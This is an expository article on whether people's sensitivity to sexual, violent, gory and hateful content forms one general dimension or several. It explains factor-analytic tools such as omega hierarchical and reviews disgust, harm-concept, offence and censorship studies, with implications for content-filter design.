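# Is sensitivity to harmful content one dimension or many?

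## What it means to ask how many dimensions there are

People differ in how much violence, sex, hate and gore they will put up with in films, news, social media and chatbot output. Sensitivity to a kind of content is how readily a person reacts against it; tolerance is the opposite. Researchers disagree about whether someone who is strict about one of these kinds is usually strict about the others. Some think a single general sensitivity underlies all these reactions. Others think people have separate sensitivities to sex, violence, gore and hate, or a general sensitivity with narrower ones beneath it. A fourth group thinks the content and its setting matter more than who is viewing it. The answer affects how many settings a content filter needs and how much an AI model can predict about a person's preferences from a few of their ratings.

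Two hypothetical viewers, Ana and Ben, rate their discomfort with fights, gore, nudity and sex in films from 0 to 10. Ana, who enjoys gory horror films but skips the sex scenes, answers 1, 1, 8 and 8. Ben, who doesn't mind sex scenes but covers his eyes when the blood starts, answers 8, 8, 1 and 1. Each averages 4.5, so anyone who looks only at the average will treat both as moderately sensitive, although each is very uncomfortable with two kinds of scene and barely bothered by the other two.

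Ana and Ben don't settle the question, because a few people like them will turn up even in a population where sensitivity is mostly one-dimensional. We need to know how common such people are, which depends on how strongly sensitivities to different kinds of content are correlated.

### From correlations to factors

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together across people. If discomfort with gore and discomfort with sex both follow a bell curve and correlate at .49, about 66 of every 100 people who are stricter than average about gore are also stricter than average about sex. At a correlation of .2 the figure is 56, and at zero it is 50, the number expected by chance.

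With four questions there are six such correlations, and with forty there are 780. Factor analysis is the usual way of finding a pattern in them. It goes back to papers on mental ability that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. In the account that Yanitski and Westbury (2026) give in *semanticfa*, which introduces a software package for analysing questionnaires, the method looks for clusters of questions whose answers correlate more strongly with one another than with the rest. It treats each cluster as the expression of one underlying dimension, called a factor. Nobody observes the factor directly. The simplest version assumes there is only one, and says that each answer has two parts:

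answer = loading × factor + remainder

The factor is the person's general sensitivity. The loading, usually between 0 and 1, is the strength of the link between that sensitivity and one particular question. The remainder takes in everything else, including the person's mood, a misread word, and whatever is peculiar to that question. (All of this assumes that the researcher has put the answers and the factor on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1.)

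If the remainders are uncorrelated, the correlation between any two questions is the product of their loadings. Four questions that all load .7 will therefore correlate with one another at .7 × .7 = .49. The table below compares that case with another invented one, in which the questions about fights and gore correlate with each other, as do those about nudity and sex, but the two pairs are only weakly correlated.

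| | One factor | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation within a pair (fights–gore, nudity–sex) | .49 | .60 |
| Correlation between the pairs | .49 | .20 |
| Eigenvalues | 2.47, .51, .51, .51 | 2.0, 1.2, .4, .4 |
| Share of variance in the first component | 62% | 50% |

A principal component is a weighted sum of the answers, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between people as possible. The next component does the same with the remaining variation. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variation it captures, measured in units of one question's variation, so the eigenvalues for four questions always add up to 4.

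In the two-pairs case, the first component weights all four questions equally, so it is equivalent to the total score, and it accounts for half of the variance. Taking that figure as proof of a single dimension would be a mistake, because no single factor can produce these correlations. If one factor did, the fights–gore correlation times the nudity–sex correlation would equal the fights–nudity correlation times the gore–sex correlation, because both products would contain the same four loadings. The products are actually .36 and .04. The second component, which has an eigenvalue of 1.2, contrasts violence with sex. Ana and Ben score the same on the first component but are at opposite ends of the second.

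Zinbarg, Yovel and colleagues (2006) note in *Estimating Generalizability to a Latent Variable* that the first component often looks like a strong general dimension when none exists.

### One factor, several factors, or both

When a single factor doesn't fit the data, there are two main ways to describe them. The first is to use several correlated factors. In the two-pairs example, each question loads .77 on its own pair's factor, and the two factors correlate at .33, so people who are strict about violence tend to be slightly stricter about sex.

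The other description has a general factor, on which every question loads, and specific factors, each shared only by the questions about one content category, such as violence or hate. It comes in two forms. In the hierarchical form, the general factor affects the answers only through the narrower factors. For example, general squeamishness makes a person stricter about violence, and that strictness affects their answers about fights and gore. In the bifactor form, as Bernaards explains in *Bifactor Rotation and Reliability Coefficients*, each question loads directly on the general factor and on at most one specific factor. In both forms, the questions in the two-pairs example load about .45 on the general factor and .63 on a specific one.

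All of these descriptions reproduce the same six correlations exactly, so a study with two content categories can't distinguish two separate but related sensitivities from one general sensitivity with two specific ones beneath it. Three categories don't help much, because the three correlations between factors are just enough to determine three loadings on a general factor, which leaves nothing to test. Testing the hierarchical model requires at least four categories. Few studies of harmful content cover that many in the same people, which is one reason the debate has continued.

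It is more useful to ask how much a general factor accounts for than whether it exists. Omega hierarchical measures this as the share of the variance in people's total scores that is due to the general factor. Zinbarg and colleagues calculate it by adding up the loadings on the general factor, squaring the sum, and dividing by the variance of the total score. In the one-factor case this is 2.8 squared over 9.88, or .79. In the two-pairs case it is 1.79 squared over 8, or .40, so 60 per cent of the variance in total scores comes from something other than general sensitivity.

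For many published questionnaires, researchers report a different statistic, Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the average correlation between answers and the number of questions. Alpha is easy to mistake for evidence of one dimension. In the one-factor example, alpha and omega hierarchical are both .79, but in the two-pairs example alpha is .67 while omega hierarchical is .40. The gap can be much larger. Zinbarg and colleagues simulated questionnaires of 20 questions in four unrelated groups, with no general factor, and alpha averaged .69.

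Real answers can show the same pattern. *The seductive beauty of latent variable models* (Revelle, 2023) describes ten questions about household activities, five stereotypically feminine (such as ironing and dusting) and five stereotypically masculine (such as changing fuses and shovelling snow). The two sets hardly correlate. Alpha for all ten is a respectable .77, but omega hierarchical is .15.

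When omega hierarchical is low and the questionnaire is otherwise reliable, Zinbarg and colleagues usually recommend a separate score for each part, because a single total can give the same score to people with very different profiles, as it does when Ana and Ben both get 4.5.

Zinbarg, Revelle and Yovel (2007) warn in *Estimating ωh for structures containing two group factors* that with only two specific factors, as in this example, the calculation needs extra assumptions, and the wrong ones can bias the result. The figure of .40 assumes that general sensitivity affects sensitivity to violence and to sex equally. Suppose instead that the general factor is the violence factor, and sensitivity to sex is only weakly related to it. The six correlations stay the same, but omega hierarchical rises to .53.

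Even a high value wouldn't show that general sensitivity is a single thing in the mind that causes the reactions. Revelle, who calls factors "convenient fictions", illustrates this with 19 body measurements from the United States Air Force. They too yield a general factor, best described as size, but size only summarises long arms or a deep chest and doesn't cause them. A total score can still be useful for predicting a particular outcome, even if it doesn't measure a single thing. Revelle's mixed set of ten questions correlated with gender at .74, while shorter sets drawn from only one of the two kinds correlated with it at between .52 and .58.

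### Why studies arrive at different counts

The number of factors depends partly on how people differ and partly on the researcher's choices. The first of those choices is which questions to ask, because factor analysis can't detect a sensitivity that the questions don't cover.

Research on disgust has the clearest example of how the choice of questions affects the number of dimensions found. Disgust is not the same as sensitivity to media content, but it overlaps with the reaction to gore, and psychologists have argued over its dimensions for decades. *Microbes, Mating, and Morality* (Tybur, Lieberman and Griskevicius, 2009) traces the history of the Disgust Scale, a widely used questionnaire. Its designers collected examples of disgusting things and sorted them by hand into eight categories. They dropped the questions about moral offences because the answers didn't vary together with the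 rest. A later revision dropped the questions about sex for the same reason. The remaining questions were mostly about bodies, dirt and death, and someone who saw only the revised version could easily conclude that disgust is fairly unified. When Tybur and colleagues put sex and morality back in, they found three factors: pathogens, sex and morality. Dropping questions that don't correlate with the rest is normal practice in building a questionnaire, but it also makes the questionnaire look more one-dimensional than the reactions it was based on.

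The number of dimensions found also depends on how the questions are worded. People tend to give similar answers to questions with similar meanings. Yanitski and Westbury found a correlation of .46 between how similar two personality questions were in meaning and how similarly people answered them. Four near-identical questions about blood will tend to form a "blood factor" for that reason alone. Even for the same scene, "does this upset you?", "does it do damage?" and "should it be banned?" may sort people differently.

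The number of dimensions a study finds also depends on its sample and methods. In *Domains of disgust sensitivity*, Petrowski, Paul and colleagues (2010) re-examined a questionnaire with 37 items, such as touching a dead body, smelling vomit or pressing on a heavily bleeding wound, each rated from 0 to 4. An earlier study of 220 people had found five factors, while studies of the related Disgust Scale had found three. Petrowski and colleagues thought that small, unrepresentative samples and the choice of statistical method most likely explained the conflict, and they analysed the answers of 2,473 people from a representative survey of German households.

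Petrowski and colleagues split the sample at random, explored one half and tested the result on the other. The first five eigenvalues in the exploratory half were 14.53, 2.57, 1.52, 1.39 and 1.04. To decide how many factors to keep, they used parallel analysis, which compares each eigenvalue with the one that random numbers would produce. The random values ran from 1.34 down to 1.23, so four factors passed. The older Kaiser rule, which keeps every eigenvalue above 1, would have kept a fifth. Even with a big sample, the final choice took judgement, and they settled on three factors because the fourth had few questions of its own, was hard to interpret and didn't match the earlier literature.

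The three factors were core disgust (vomit, rotten food), animal reminder disgust (corpses, wounds) and contamination disgust (other people's poor hygiene). Their correlations in the second half of the sample ranged from .71 to .88, which is very high. If one general factor accounts for those correlations, its loadings on the three are roughly .88, .80 and 1.0, which would make contamination disgust almost indistinguishable from disgust in general. Yet a one-factor model fitted clearly worse than the three-factor model.

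The case for choosing three factors over five is weaker than it looks. None of the models fit well. On a common fit index where the authors wanted at least .95, the one-factor model scored .75, the three-factor model .82 and the five-factor model .83. The case against five factors rested on another index, AIC, which combines a measure of fit with a penalty for complexity. Lower is better, and the five-factor model's AIC was nearly double the others'. But AIC also grows with the number of people in the analysis, and a figure that large suggests that the five-factor model was fitted to the whole sample instead of half of it, which would make the comparison meaningless.

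None of the 37 questions was about sex, so the study has no data on how Ana's kind of strictness relates to Ben's. In Curtis and de Barra (2018), *The structure and function of pathogen disgust*, more than 2,500 people, most British or American, used a sliding scale to rate 75 written scenarios, including some about sex. One statistical rule suggested six factors: hygiene, animals, sex, atypical appearance, lesions and food. The food factor was weak, and a five-factor version merged it with the animal factor. A single factor was also defensible, since only one of the 75 scenarios had a loading below .40 on it. The correlations between the six factors ranged from .31 to .57, or from .39 to .76 after a correction for measurement error. These correlations are easily compatible with having both a general factor and specific ones.

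Besides counting factors, we can check whether they differ in other respects, such as the gap between women's and men's scores. In the German study, women scored higher than men on all three factors by about the same amount, between .44 and .51 of a standard deviation. In Curtis and de Barra's study, the gap ranged from .16 for atypical appearance to .70 for sex and .82 for animals. A single score would hide that variation, which is a better reason to treat sex as a separate factor than any rule about eigenvalues.

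These rules often give different answers, both in research on disgust and in other fields. In *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics* (2026), a study of software measurements, parallel analysis suggested 22 factors and the Kaiser rule 8, while theory predicted 5. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a split between one factor and two, which the researchers resolved using earlier theory. Translations of the same questionnaire can also yield different numbers of factors. Martoni, Rancoita and colleagues (2017), in *Validating the Italian Version of the Disgust and Propensity Scale-Revised*, found four factors in 16 questions about how easily disgust arises and how much it bothers people. *Factor Structure, Reliability, and Validity of the Japanese Version* reports two factors for the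 same 16 questions in Japanese.

A count of dimensions isn't very useful without the questions, the sample and the size of the correlations behind it. Response style and a lack of measurement invariance can distort even a careful study. Response style is a habit, such as using the high end of every scale, that can make unrelated questions correlate. Measurement invariance is lacking when a questionnaire doesn't measure the same thing in the same way in every group.

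### Categories of content are not dimensions of people

Technology companies divide harmful content into categories so that software can detect it and people can write rules about it. These categories do not necessarily correspond to separate human sensitivities.

The number of categories in a list of harmful content is a doubtful guide to how many separate sensitivities people have, because such lists vary in length. A table in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) gives four categories for Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety: hate and fairness, sexual, violence, and self-harm. *PluriHarms* (2026), a study of how people judge AI harm, lists 16, including fraud, election interference and invasion of privacy.

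Designers often draw the lines between categories for technical reasons. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small classifier with seven categories, adapted from an industry standard that has 12. Its designers merged categories when one had too little public training data to stand alone, or when a machine could recognise both by the same features. They merged hate and defamation because both attack an identifiable target. That makes sense for a classifier, but it isn't evidence that people who are unusually bothered by racial slurs are also unusually bothered by libel.

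The same label can also cover different material. OpenAI's moderation system defines its sexual category as content meant to arouse, while Azure's includes language about anatomy and romantic relationships. A viewer could be strict about content meant to arouse but relaxed about much of what Azure's category covers.

Researchers' own categories are no more reliable as a guide to how people's reactions group. Curtis and de Barra built their scenarios around six routes by which diseases spread, including sexual contact, and expected reactions to group by route. Instead, scenarios about promiscuity formed a separate factor, while those about genital sores grouped with other sores and wounds.

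Unlike a content category, a dimension also requires people to differ. Child sexual abuse material is a separate hazard in the 12-part standard, and the seven-category classifier always flags it at maximum severity. But if nearly everyone in a survey rejected it equally strongly, there would be almost no variation to correlate with anything else, and factor analysis would find no dimension there.

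## The case for one general sensitivity

The simplest view is that people differ mainly in how readily they see harm or take offence, whatever the subject. Someone who calls an office prank bullying will probably also call a clumsy remark prejudice and think a novel can do lasting damage to a vulnerable reader. Someone less sensitive will see little harm in any of these. If this view is right, viewers like Ana and Ben are rare, and a filter with one dial from lenient to strict would suit most people fairly well.

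Most of the evidence for one general sensitivity comes from questionnaires about harm and offence. The main theoretical support comes from psychologists who think people judge every kind of wrongdoing by asking who is hurting whom.

### How broadly people define harm

The questionnaire most directly relevant to this question grew out of the psychologist Nick Haslam's 2016 argument that words such as "trauma", "bullying" and "prejudice" had been broadening in meaning for decades. He called this process concept creep. A word can creep sideways to new kinds of case, as when people began to speak of bullying at work and not only at school, or downwards to milder cases, as when people count hearing about a terrible event as trauma. Haslam attributed all of this to a growing sensitivity to harm. If he was right, the change should have gone further in some people than in others at any given time,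 and those who use one of these words broadly should tend to use the rest broadly too.

In *Concept Creepers* (2019), Haslam, McGrath and colleagues looked for such people in two studies, using 24 questions, six each on bullying, prejudice, trauma and abuse. High scorers tended to be sensitive to injustice, whether they were victims or only witnesses. But the researchers decided themselves which cases were narrow and which were broad, and six questions were too few to measure any one concept reliably.

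To fix these problems, McGrath and Haslam (2020), in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, started again with four concepts: bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. They charted how researchers' definitions of each had widened over time and wrote 66 short vignettes to cover the range. One of the trauma vignettes describes a fifteen-year-old boy who finds it hard to make friends after his family moves to another state. One of the prejudice vignettes describes a woman in a shopping mall who clutches her purse, without realising it, as two African American men walk towards her. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that each vignette was an example of its concept, and stronger agreement indicated a broader concept.

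In the first of three studies, 350 American online workers rated all 66 vignettes. McGrath and Haslam split the workers randomly into two halves and used one half's ratings to shorten the scale. They dropped vignettes that did badly on several checks, such as how much the answers varied and how well they correlated with answers to other vignettes about the same concept, until ten remained for each concept. The shortened scale was still reliable in the other half.

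This procedure avoids the selection problem that affected the Disgust Scale. McGrath and Haslam chose vignettes for how well they worked within a concept, so the selection can't easily explain why answers about different concepts correlate. They also left out abuse and addiction because these might overlap with the other four concepts, and leaving them out should, if anything, have lowered the correlations.

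The correlations were positive in every sample. The researchers then fit a hierarchical model in which each vignette loads on its concept and the four concepts load on a general factor.

| | Online workers (350) | Online workers (301) | Undergraduates (341) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations between concepts | .29 to .47 | .32 to .50 | .23 to .47 |
| Loading of bullying on the general factor | .86 | .78 | .74 |
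| Loading of prejudice | .64 | .74 | .74 |
| Loading of trauma | .58 | .60 | .59 |
| Loading of mental disorder | .59 | .55 | .46 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | .05 | .06 | .05 |
| CFI (higher is better) | .81 | .78 | .77 |

The strongest correlation, .50, was between bullying and prejudice in the second sample. It implies that about two thirds of people with a broader than average concept of bullying also had a broader than average concept of prejudice. The weakest, .23, was between bullying and mental disorder among the undergraduates, and it implies an overlap of 57%, not far above chance. McGrath and Haslam point out that bullying and prejudice are similar, so a correlation between them is unsurprising, while a link between bullying and mental disorder is harder to explain without a general factor. That argument is reasonable, but it makes the weakest correlation the most important evidence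 for a general factor.

Alpha for all 40 vignettes was .89 in the first sample, although the average correlation between two vignettes was only .17. McGrath and Haslam don't report omega hierarchical, but their loadings, reliabilities and standard deviations imply a value of roughly .70 in the two samples of online workers and .61 among the undergraduates. The general factor therefore accounts for about two thirds of the variation in total scores, which is much closer to the invented one-factor example (.79) than to the example with two pairs (.40).

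Of the two fit indices, RMSEA was good throughout, but CFI was well short of the usual target of .95. McGrath and Haslam say they deliberately built a varied scale and weren't trying to optimise its fit. The low correlations between answers also hold CFI down, because it measures how much a model improves on one in which no answers correlate. A more serious gap is that they tested only the hierarchical model, without comparing it with four correlated factors or a single factor with no subfactors. The results therefore show that a general factor is plausible, but not that the data require one.

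### Who has broad concepts of harm

A general habit of applying categories broadly can't account for much of the pattern in these scores. McGrath and Haslam tested for such a habit by asking 17 questions, such as whether yeast is an animal and whether chess is a sport. People who said yes more often had slightly broader concepts of harm in the second sample (a correlation of .22) but slightly narrower ones among the undergraduates (−.12).

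In the second sample, the best predictors of concept breadth were the weight people gave to suffering when judging right and wrong, which correlated with breadth at .44, and political liberalism, at .40. These and five other predictors explained 34 per cent of the variation in scores. Among the undergraduates, liberalism was more weakly correlated with breadth (.16), and seven predictors explained only 12 per cent of the variation. The clearest predictors for undergraduates were being female and being prone to negative emotions. Women had broader concepts than men in both samples. Age made no significant difference in the second sample, whose participants were aged 19 to 74.

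The data only weakly support the idea that people with broad concepts of harm are themselves easily hurt. In the second sample, concept breadth correlated at .18 with how strongly people react to seeing others treated unfairly, but at only .03 with how strongly they react to being treated unfairly themselves. Among the undergraduates, it correlated at .21 with sympathy for people in trouble, but its correlation with a tendency to become distressed in tense situations was only .10 and not statistically significant.

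So the scale measures whether people think a word applies, which is close to judged harm but narrower than sensitivity to content. Someone can agree that a story describes prejudice without being upset by it or wanting it removed. Still, where people draw the line seems to affect their other judgements. In *Broad concepts of sexism predict polarized moral judgments of victims and perpetrators*, Chan and Haslam (2019) measured how broadly 201 Americans defined sexual harassment and gender discrimination. Those with broader definitions felt more moral concern for the woman in a story about workplace sexism and condemned the men in it more strongly. The breadth of people's definitions predicted these reactions better than their liberalism or gender did.

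Even a single concept may be broad in more than one way. *Individual differences in the expansiveness of mental disorder concepts* describes two separate scales, one for how readily people count new kinds of problem as mental disorders and one for how readily they count milder problems. The two scales correlate only moderately, although both are related to the general scale. The equivalent for on-screen content would be the difference between objecting to more kinds of content and objecting to milder examples of the same kinds.

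### Taking offence and fearing words

*Offense-Taking (2006)* introduced a scale intended to measure offence more directly, with 16 questions about how prone people are to taking it. The scale was reasonably reliable, with an alpha of .86 or .87 and a correlation of .76 between scores four weeks apart. People with high scores were more hostile, less forgiving and less satisfied with life.

The answers split into two components, how easily a person takes offence and how badly it disrupts them, rather than into kinds of content. Someone who takes offence several times a day but soon forgets it differs from someone who is rarely offended but stays upset for a week. Sensitivity could therefore have more than one dimension even if each person were equally sensitive to sex, violence and hate.

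The scale is also based on a definition of offence as the feeling of being deprived of something one is rightfully due. This definition suits insults and slights but fits a gory surgery scene rather badly, because the scene doesn't deprive the viewer of anything.

A general tendency to take offence seems to have consequences outside questionnaires. In *You're offended, I'm offended!*, Bernerth (2020) developed a measure of what he calls the proclivity to be offended and tested it on employees. Supervisors rated those who scored higher as worse at their jobs, less helpful beyond their formal duties and more likely to engage in counterproductive behaviour. These employees also reported being less satisfied with their jobs and less engaged in them. Their views of how fairly their employer behaved helped explain these links.

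The supervisors' ratings are valuable because they don't depend on how the employees fill in questionnaires. Someone who ticks the high end of every scale won't get a bad review for that reason alone. But as with Revelle's questions about household activities, a score can predict well even if it reflects more than one dimension.

The Words Can Harm Scale comes closest to the worries behind content moderation. Its ten statements are about whether language can do lasting psychological damage. In *The words can harm scale* (2026), Pratt, Jones and colleagues gave it to 956 American adults chosen to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 100 on a slider. The average was 45 for "I could be left emotionally scarred by something I read", and 66 for a statement that even a simple phrase can traumatise someone vulnerable.

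All ten statements loaded between .67 and .83 on a single factor, which explained 55 per cent of the variance, and alpha was .92. When 756 of the participants answered again two weeks later, their scores correlated at .80 with their earlier ones, so people's positions on the scale are fairly stable.

The case for exactly one factor is a little weaker than those figures suggest. Parallel analysis allowed up to three, and Pratt and colleagues chose one because the eigenvalues dropped sharply after the first. The one-factor model fit the answers from two weeks later poorly (CFI = .89, RMSEA = .14). Some statements evidently have more in common than the general belief can explain, perhaps because several are specifically about reading. The second set of answers also came from the same people, so it can't show that the structure would hold in anyone else.

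People who scored higher on the scale tended to support restrictions more. Scores correlated at .42 with support for trigger warnings, .36 with a belief in the importance of silencing harmful views and .52 with support for censorship from above. Correlations with symptoms of anxiety (.21) and depression (.16) were weaker. This suggests that people who judge content harmful often also support banning it, but part of the censorship correlation is probably political, because one of the censorship questions is about shutting down right-wing websites.

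The scale doesn't measure whether people worry about the same words. Its statements mention "certain kinds of speech", "a triggering idea" and "something I read" without specifying the content. Someone thinking of explicit sex and someone thinking of descriptions of torture could get the same score.

### One template for every wrong

The theory of dyadic morality offers a reason to expect a single sensitivity. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) proposed that people understand every moral wrong as involving two minds, one that intends harm and one that suffers it. Schein and Gray (2018) give the fullest statement of the theory in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, where they admit that the early claims had "outpaced the evidence" and try to close the gap.

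Schein and Gray begin with a made-up verb: "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." Readers don't know what gishing is, but they immediately think the man did something wrong. Schein and Gray conclude that people compare an act with a mental template of an agent intentionally damaging a vulnerable victim. The closer the match, the worse the act seems. A chief executive who hits a two-year-old across the face fits the template almost perfectly. A one-year-old who squashes an ant hardly fits it, because toddlers seem to intend little and ants seem to feel little.

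Schein and Gray use "harm" to mean harm as the person judging perceives it. They treat it as a matter of degree and think people sense it before reasoning about it. For an act to seem immoral, it must also break a norm and arouse bad feeling. Spitting in your own soup before eating it is disgusting and breaks a norm, but most people wouldn't call it immoral in the way theft is. Schein and Gray think this is because it has no victim.

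The hard cases are acts that people condemn although no one appears to get hurt. In one study, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people why it would be wrong for a brother and sister to have loving, consensual and safe sex. Whenever someone mentioned a possible harm, such as children with deformities, the interviewer pointed out that this couldn't happen in the story. Eventually people ran out of reasons but still said it was wrong. Haidt took this as evidence that their judgement had never been based on those reasons. In his moral foundations theory, purity is a moral concern separate from harm.

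Schein and Gray reply that the story was harmless only according to the researchers. When other psychologists asked participants about it, the participants still saw plenty of harm. Under the theory, the link between harm and wrongness also runs the other way, so people tend to see a victim once an act seems wrong. Gray, Schein and Ward (2014), in *The myth of harmless wrongs in moral cognition*, call this dyadic completion and argue that it happens automatically. For example, John Harvey Kellogg, the creator of the cereal, called masturbation impure and also quoted a claim that neither plague nor war had been so disastrous for humanity. Schein and Gray also list pornography among the things that people condemn as harmful, if we take people's stated reasons at face value.

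In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022) went on to attack the idea of purity itself. They reviewed how papers published between 1990 and 2019 had defined or measured it and found about nine different meanings, from respecting God to not eating gross things. They argue that these meanings share only the absence of obvious harm to another person. They conclude that purity is too mixed a category to be a separate basis for moral judgement, and that what people call impure is better understood as something their culture has taught them to see as harmful.

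The most recent overview, Gray and Pratt's *Morality in our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics* (2025), makes the same claim more broadly. They argue that everyone builds perceptions of harm from intention, causation and suffering, but that culture affects where people see these elements. A reply published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology discusses whether a theory that reduces so many moral concerns to one is too good to be true.

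The theory could be right without people having one general sensitivity. It is about how each person arrives at a judgement, whereas the question here is how people differ. Ana might object to sex scenes because she thinks they exploit the actors, and Ben might object to gore because he thinks it makes viewers callous. Both would be comparing what they see with the same template, but they would object to different scenes.

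Schein and Gray wouldn't deny this, since they explain moral disagreement by saying that people see harm in different places. In later work from Gray's circle, *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (2026), Womick, Kubin and colleagues asked who people think is especially vulnerable to harm and mistreatment. Across twelve studies, they distinguished four clusters of potential victims: the environment, marginalised groups (which they call "the Othered"), the powerful and the divine. If people's views of how vulnerable each cluster is vary independently, a shared template could produce several sensitivities.

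The theory also largely leaves out plain disgust. Schein and Gray use perceived harm to separate what is immoral from what is merely disgusting, so their theory doesn't cover a viewer who can't bear the sight of blood but sees nothing wrong with showing it. That viewer may well still want a filter.

### Whether it extends to sex and gore

None of the four questionnaires has questions about sexual content or gore. The Harm Concept Breadth Scale covers prejudice, which overlaps with hate, and bullying, which can involve violence. Chan and Haslam studied sexual harassment, but that is a form of mistreatment, and a person can define it broadly without minding nudity or sex scenes between consenting adults. The general factor in this research may therefore cover only mistreatment and psychological injury.

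McGrath and Haslam's second sample comes closest to testing for a general sensitivity, because participants also said how much purity mattered to them in judging right and wrong. Purity includes traditional concerns about chastity and the body, so it is the study's closest measure to strictness about sex. If people had one general readiness to object, those with broader concepts of harm should also have cared more about purity, but the correlation was −.03. McGrath and Haslam had expected no link because they considered concept breadth specific to harm.

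This isn't decisive, because valuing purity is not the same as disliking a sex scene. Supporters of dyadic morality could also say that the purity questions are a jumble, although the answers were fairly consistent (alpha = .89). A better reply is that people who value purity do see harm, but in unchaste or irreverent acts that the vignettes never mention. That would preserve the idea of a common template, but it would mean giving up the claim that someone who readily sees harm in one subject will readily see it in the others.

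## The case for separate sensitivities to sex, violence, gore and hate

Other researchers think that reactions to sex, violence, gore and hate are largely separate traits. If they are right, Ana and Ben are not unusual. Someone's reaction to a sex scene would be a poor guide to their reaction to a stabbing or a racist joke, and a filter with one control for all four would suit few people well.

The evidence comes from surveys about censorship and questionnaires about disgust, morbid curiosity and moral concerns. Each covers only two or three of the four kinds of content, so the case for four separate sensitivities depends on combining several studies.

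### What people would ban

The most direct test is a telephone survey of 304 adults in Seminole County, Florida, reported in *Correlates of Support for Censorship of Sexual, Sexually Violent, and Violent Media* (Fisher, Cook and Shirkey, 1994). Between 71 and 77 per cent supported banning sexually violent media, depending on the question, and 47 to 54 per cent supported banning violent media without sex. Only 32 per cent supported banning sexually explicit films without violence, and 28 per cent supported banning such videotapes.

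Those percentages alone are compatible with a single sensitivity, because people might differ only in how strict they are. The most tolerant people would ban nothing, slightly stricter people would ban only sexual violence, stricter people still would add ordinary violence, and the strictest would add sex.

The better evidence is that a principal component analysis of the answers produced two clear components, one for banning sexual media and one for banning both violent and sexually violent media. People who wanted to ban rape scenes also tended to want to ban other violence, so they seem to have treated sexual violence more as violence than as sex.

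A single sensitivity could produce a second component by accident, because yes-or-no answers correlate less when far more people say yes to one question than to the other. Suppose that 30 per cent of people would ban sexual media, 50 per cent violent media and 74 per cent sexually violent media, and that anyone who would ban one kind would also ban the kinds that more people would ban. Answers about sexual and sexually violent media would then correlate at only .39, even though one sensitivity explains them completely. Answers about violent media would correlate at .65 with answers about sexual media and .59 with answers about sexually violent media, so there would be no reason to expect violent media to group with sexually violent media. In Florida the two did group together, which suggests that the split reflects the content and not just the popularity of each ban.

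The two components also correlated differently with other traits. Support for banning sexual media correlated more strongly than support for banning violent media with age, gender, authoritarianism (valuing order, obedience and conformity), conservative views about sex and stereotyped views about men's and women's roles. The same was true for concern about pornography's effects and support for a local campaign against it. This is to be expected for sexual conservatism. The results for age, gender and authoritarianism are stronger evidence of separate sensitivities, since a single sensitivity should have given these traits similar correlations with both kinds of ban. The survey is less informative about who wants to ban violent media, probably because the researchers chose most of the traits with pornography in mind.

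Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who rejected stereotyped sex roles were less willing than others to ban sexual media and less worried about its effects. Some prominent feminists were campaigning against pornography at the time.

Only 23.5 per cent of the 1,291 eligible adults whom the interviewers contacted completed the survey, so its percentages may be well off for the county as a whole. Refusals are less likely to have created the two components. The local campaign is a bigger worry, because it gave residents a reason to form a view about pornography but not about violence. That could have made the two attitudes more separate than they would be elsewhere.

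The figures are also more than thirty years old. *The Widening Gender Gap in Opposition to Pornography, 1975-2012* found that opposition declined faster among American men than among women over that period, so the link between gender and attitudes to sexual media is probably stronger now than at the time of the Seminole County phone survey.

### Pornography and hate speech

Fisher and colleagues didn't ask about hate. *Who Wants to Censor Pornography and Hate Speech?* (2004), by the communication researcher Jennifer Lambe, examines how demographic, psychological and political characteristics relate to attitudes towards each. In a later summary of her research, Lambe says some of these characteristics relate differently to a willingness to censor the two. She concludes that researchers need to understand why particular people want to censor particular kinds of expression.

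Lambe also developed the Willingness to Censor scale, which has 49 questions, one for each combination of seven kinds of content and seven media. The content includes pornography, hate speech, defamation and political speech, and the media range from demonstrations to the internet. All the questions are about government censorship, so they measure support for a ban, not whether the content upsets the person answering.

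Right-wing authoritarianism is the clearest example of a characteristic that affects attitudes to pornography and hate speech differently. It combines submission to established authority with conventional values and hostility to those who break with them. The National Communication Association's *How authoritarianism and extraversion relate to censorship* (2025) describes a survey in which Kayla Wentzel and Lambe gave a revised version of the right-wing authoritarianism scale to 2,850 American adults. Right-wing authoritarians were more willing than others to censor pornography, political speech and defamation, but less willing to censor hate speech, speech about abortion and speech that invades privacy. Their total censorship scores were slightly on the tolerant side, even though they were stricter than average about pornography.

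Left-wing authoritarianism, which combines similar tendencies with left-wing aims, was associated with more willingness to censor all seven kinds of content, which looks more like a general sensitivity. But the signs of these correlations don't show their size, and with 2,850 people and the one-tailed tests that Wentzel and Lambe used, even a correlation of .03 would be statistically significant. If politics has only a small effect in opposite directions on attitudes to pornography and hate speech, those attitudes could still be positively correlated overall.

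Religion divides people much more strongly over pornography. *The Pornography Debate* analysed answers from 1,676 Americans to the 2014 General Social Survey, a large national survey. With other characteristics held at their averages, the least religious people had a 9 per cent chance of supporting censorship of pornography and the most religious had a 57 per cent chance. Religion has no such consistent effect on attitudes to expression in general. In *The Relevance of People's Attitudes Towards Freedom of Expression*, Naab (2012) reviewed research from many countries and found mixed results for religiosity, age, gender, conservatism and authoritarianism. The results varied with the content, the speaker, the medium and the way researchers measured tolerance.

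Other characteristics seem to make people stricter about all kinds of content. In the studies Naab reviewed, people who felt insecure or were more neurotic were less tolerant of expression, while those who were open-minded or trusted others were more tolerant. FIRE's *2022 College Free Speech Rankings* (2022), from an American group that campaigns for free speech, cites earlier research that found women more likely than men to support censoring offensive, sexual or violent material. Two studies in *Political ideologies and support for censorship* found that people were somewhat consistent in how much they would censor works with different political content.

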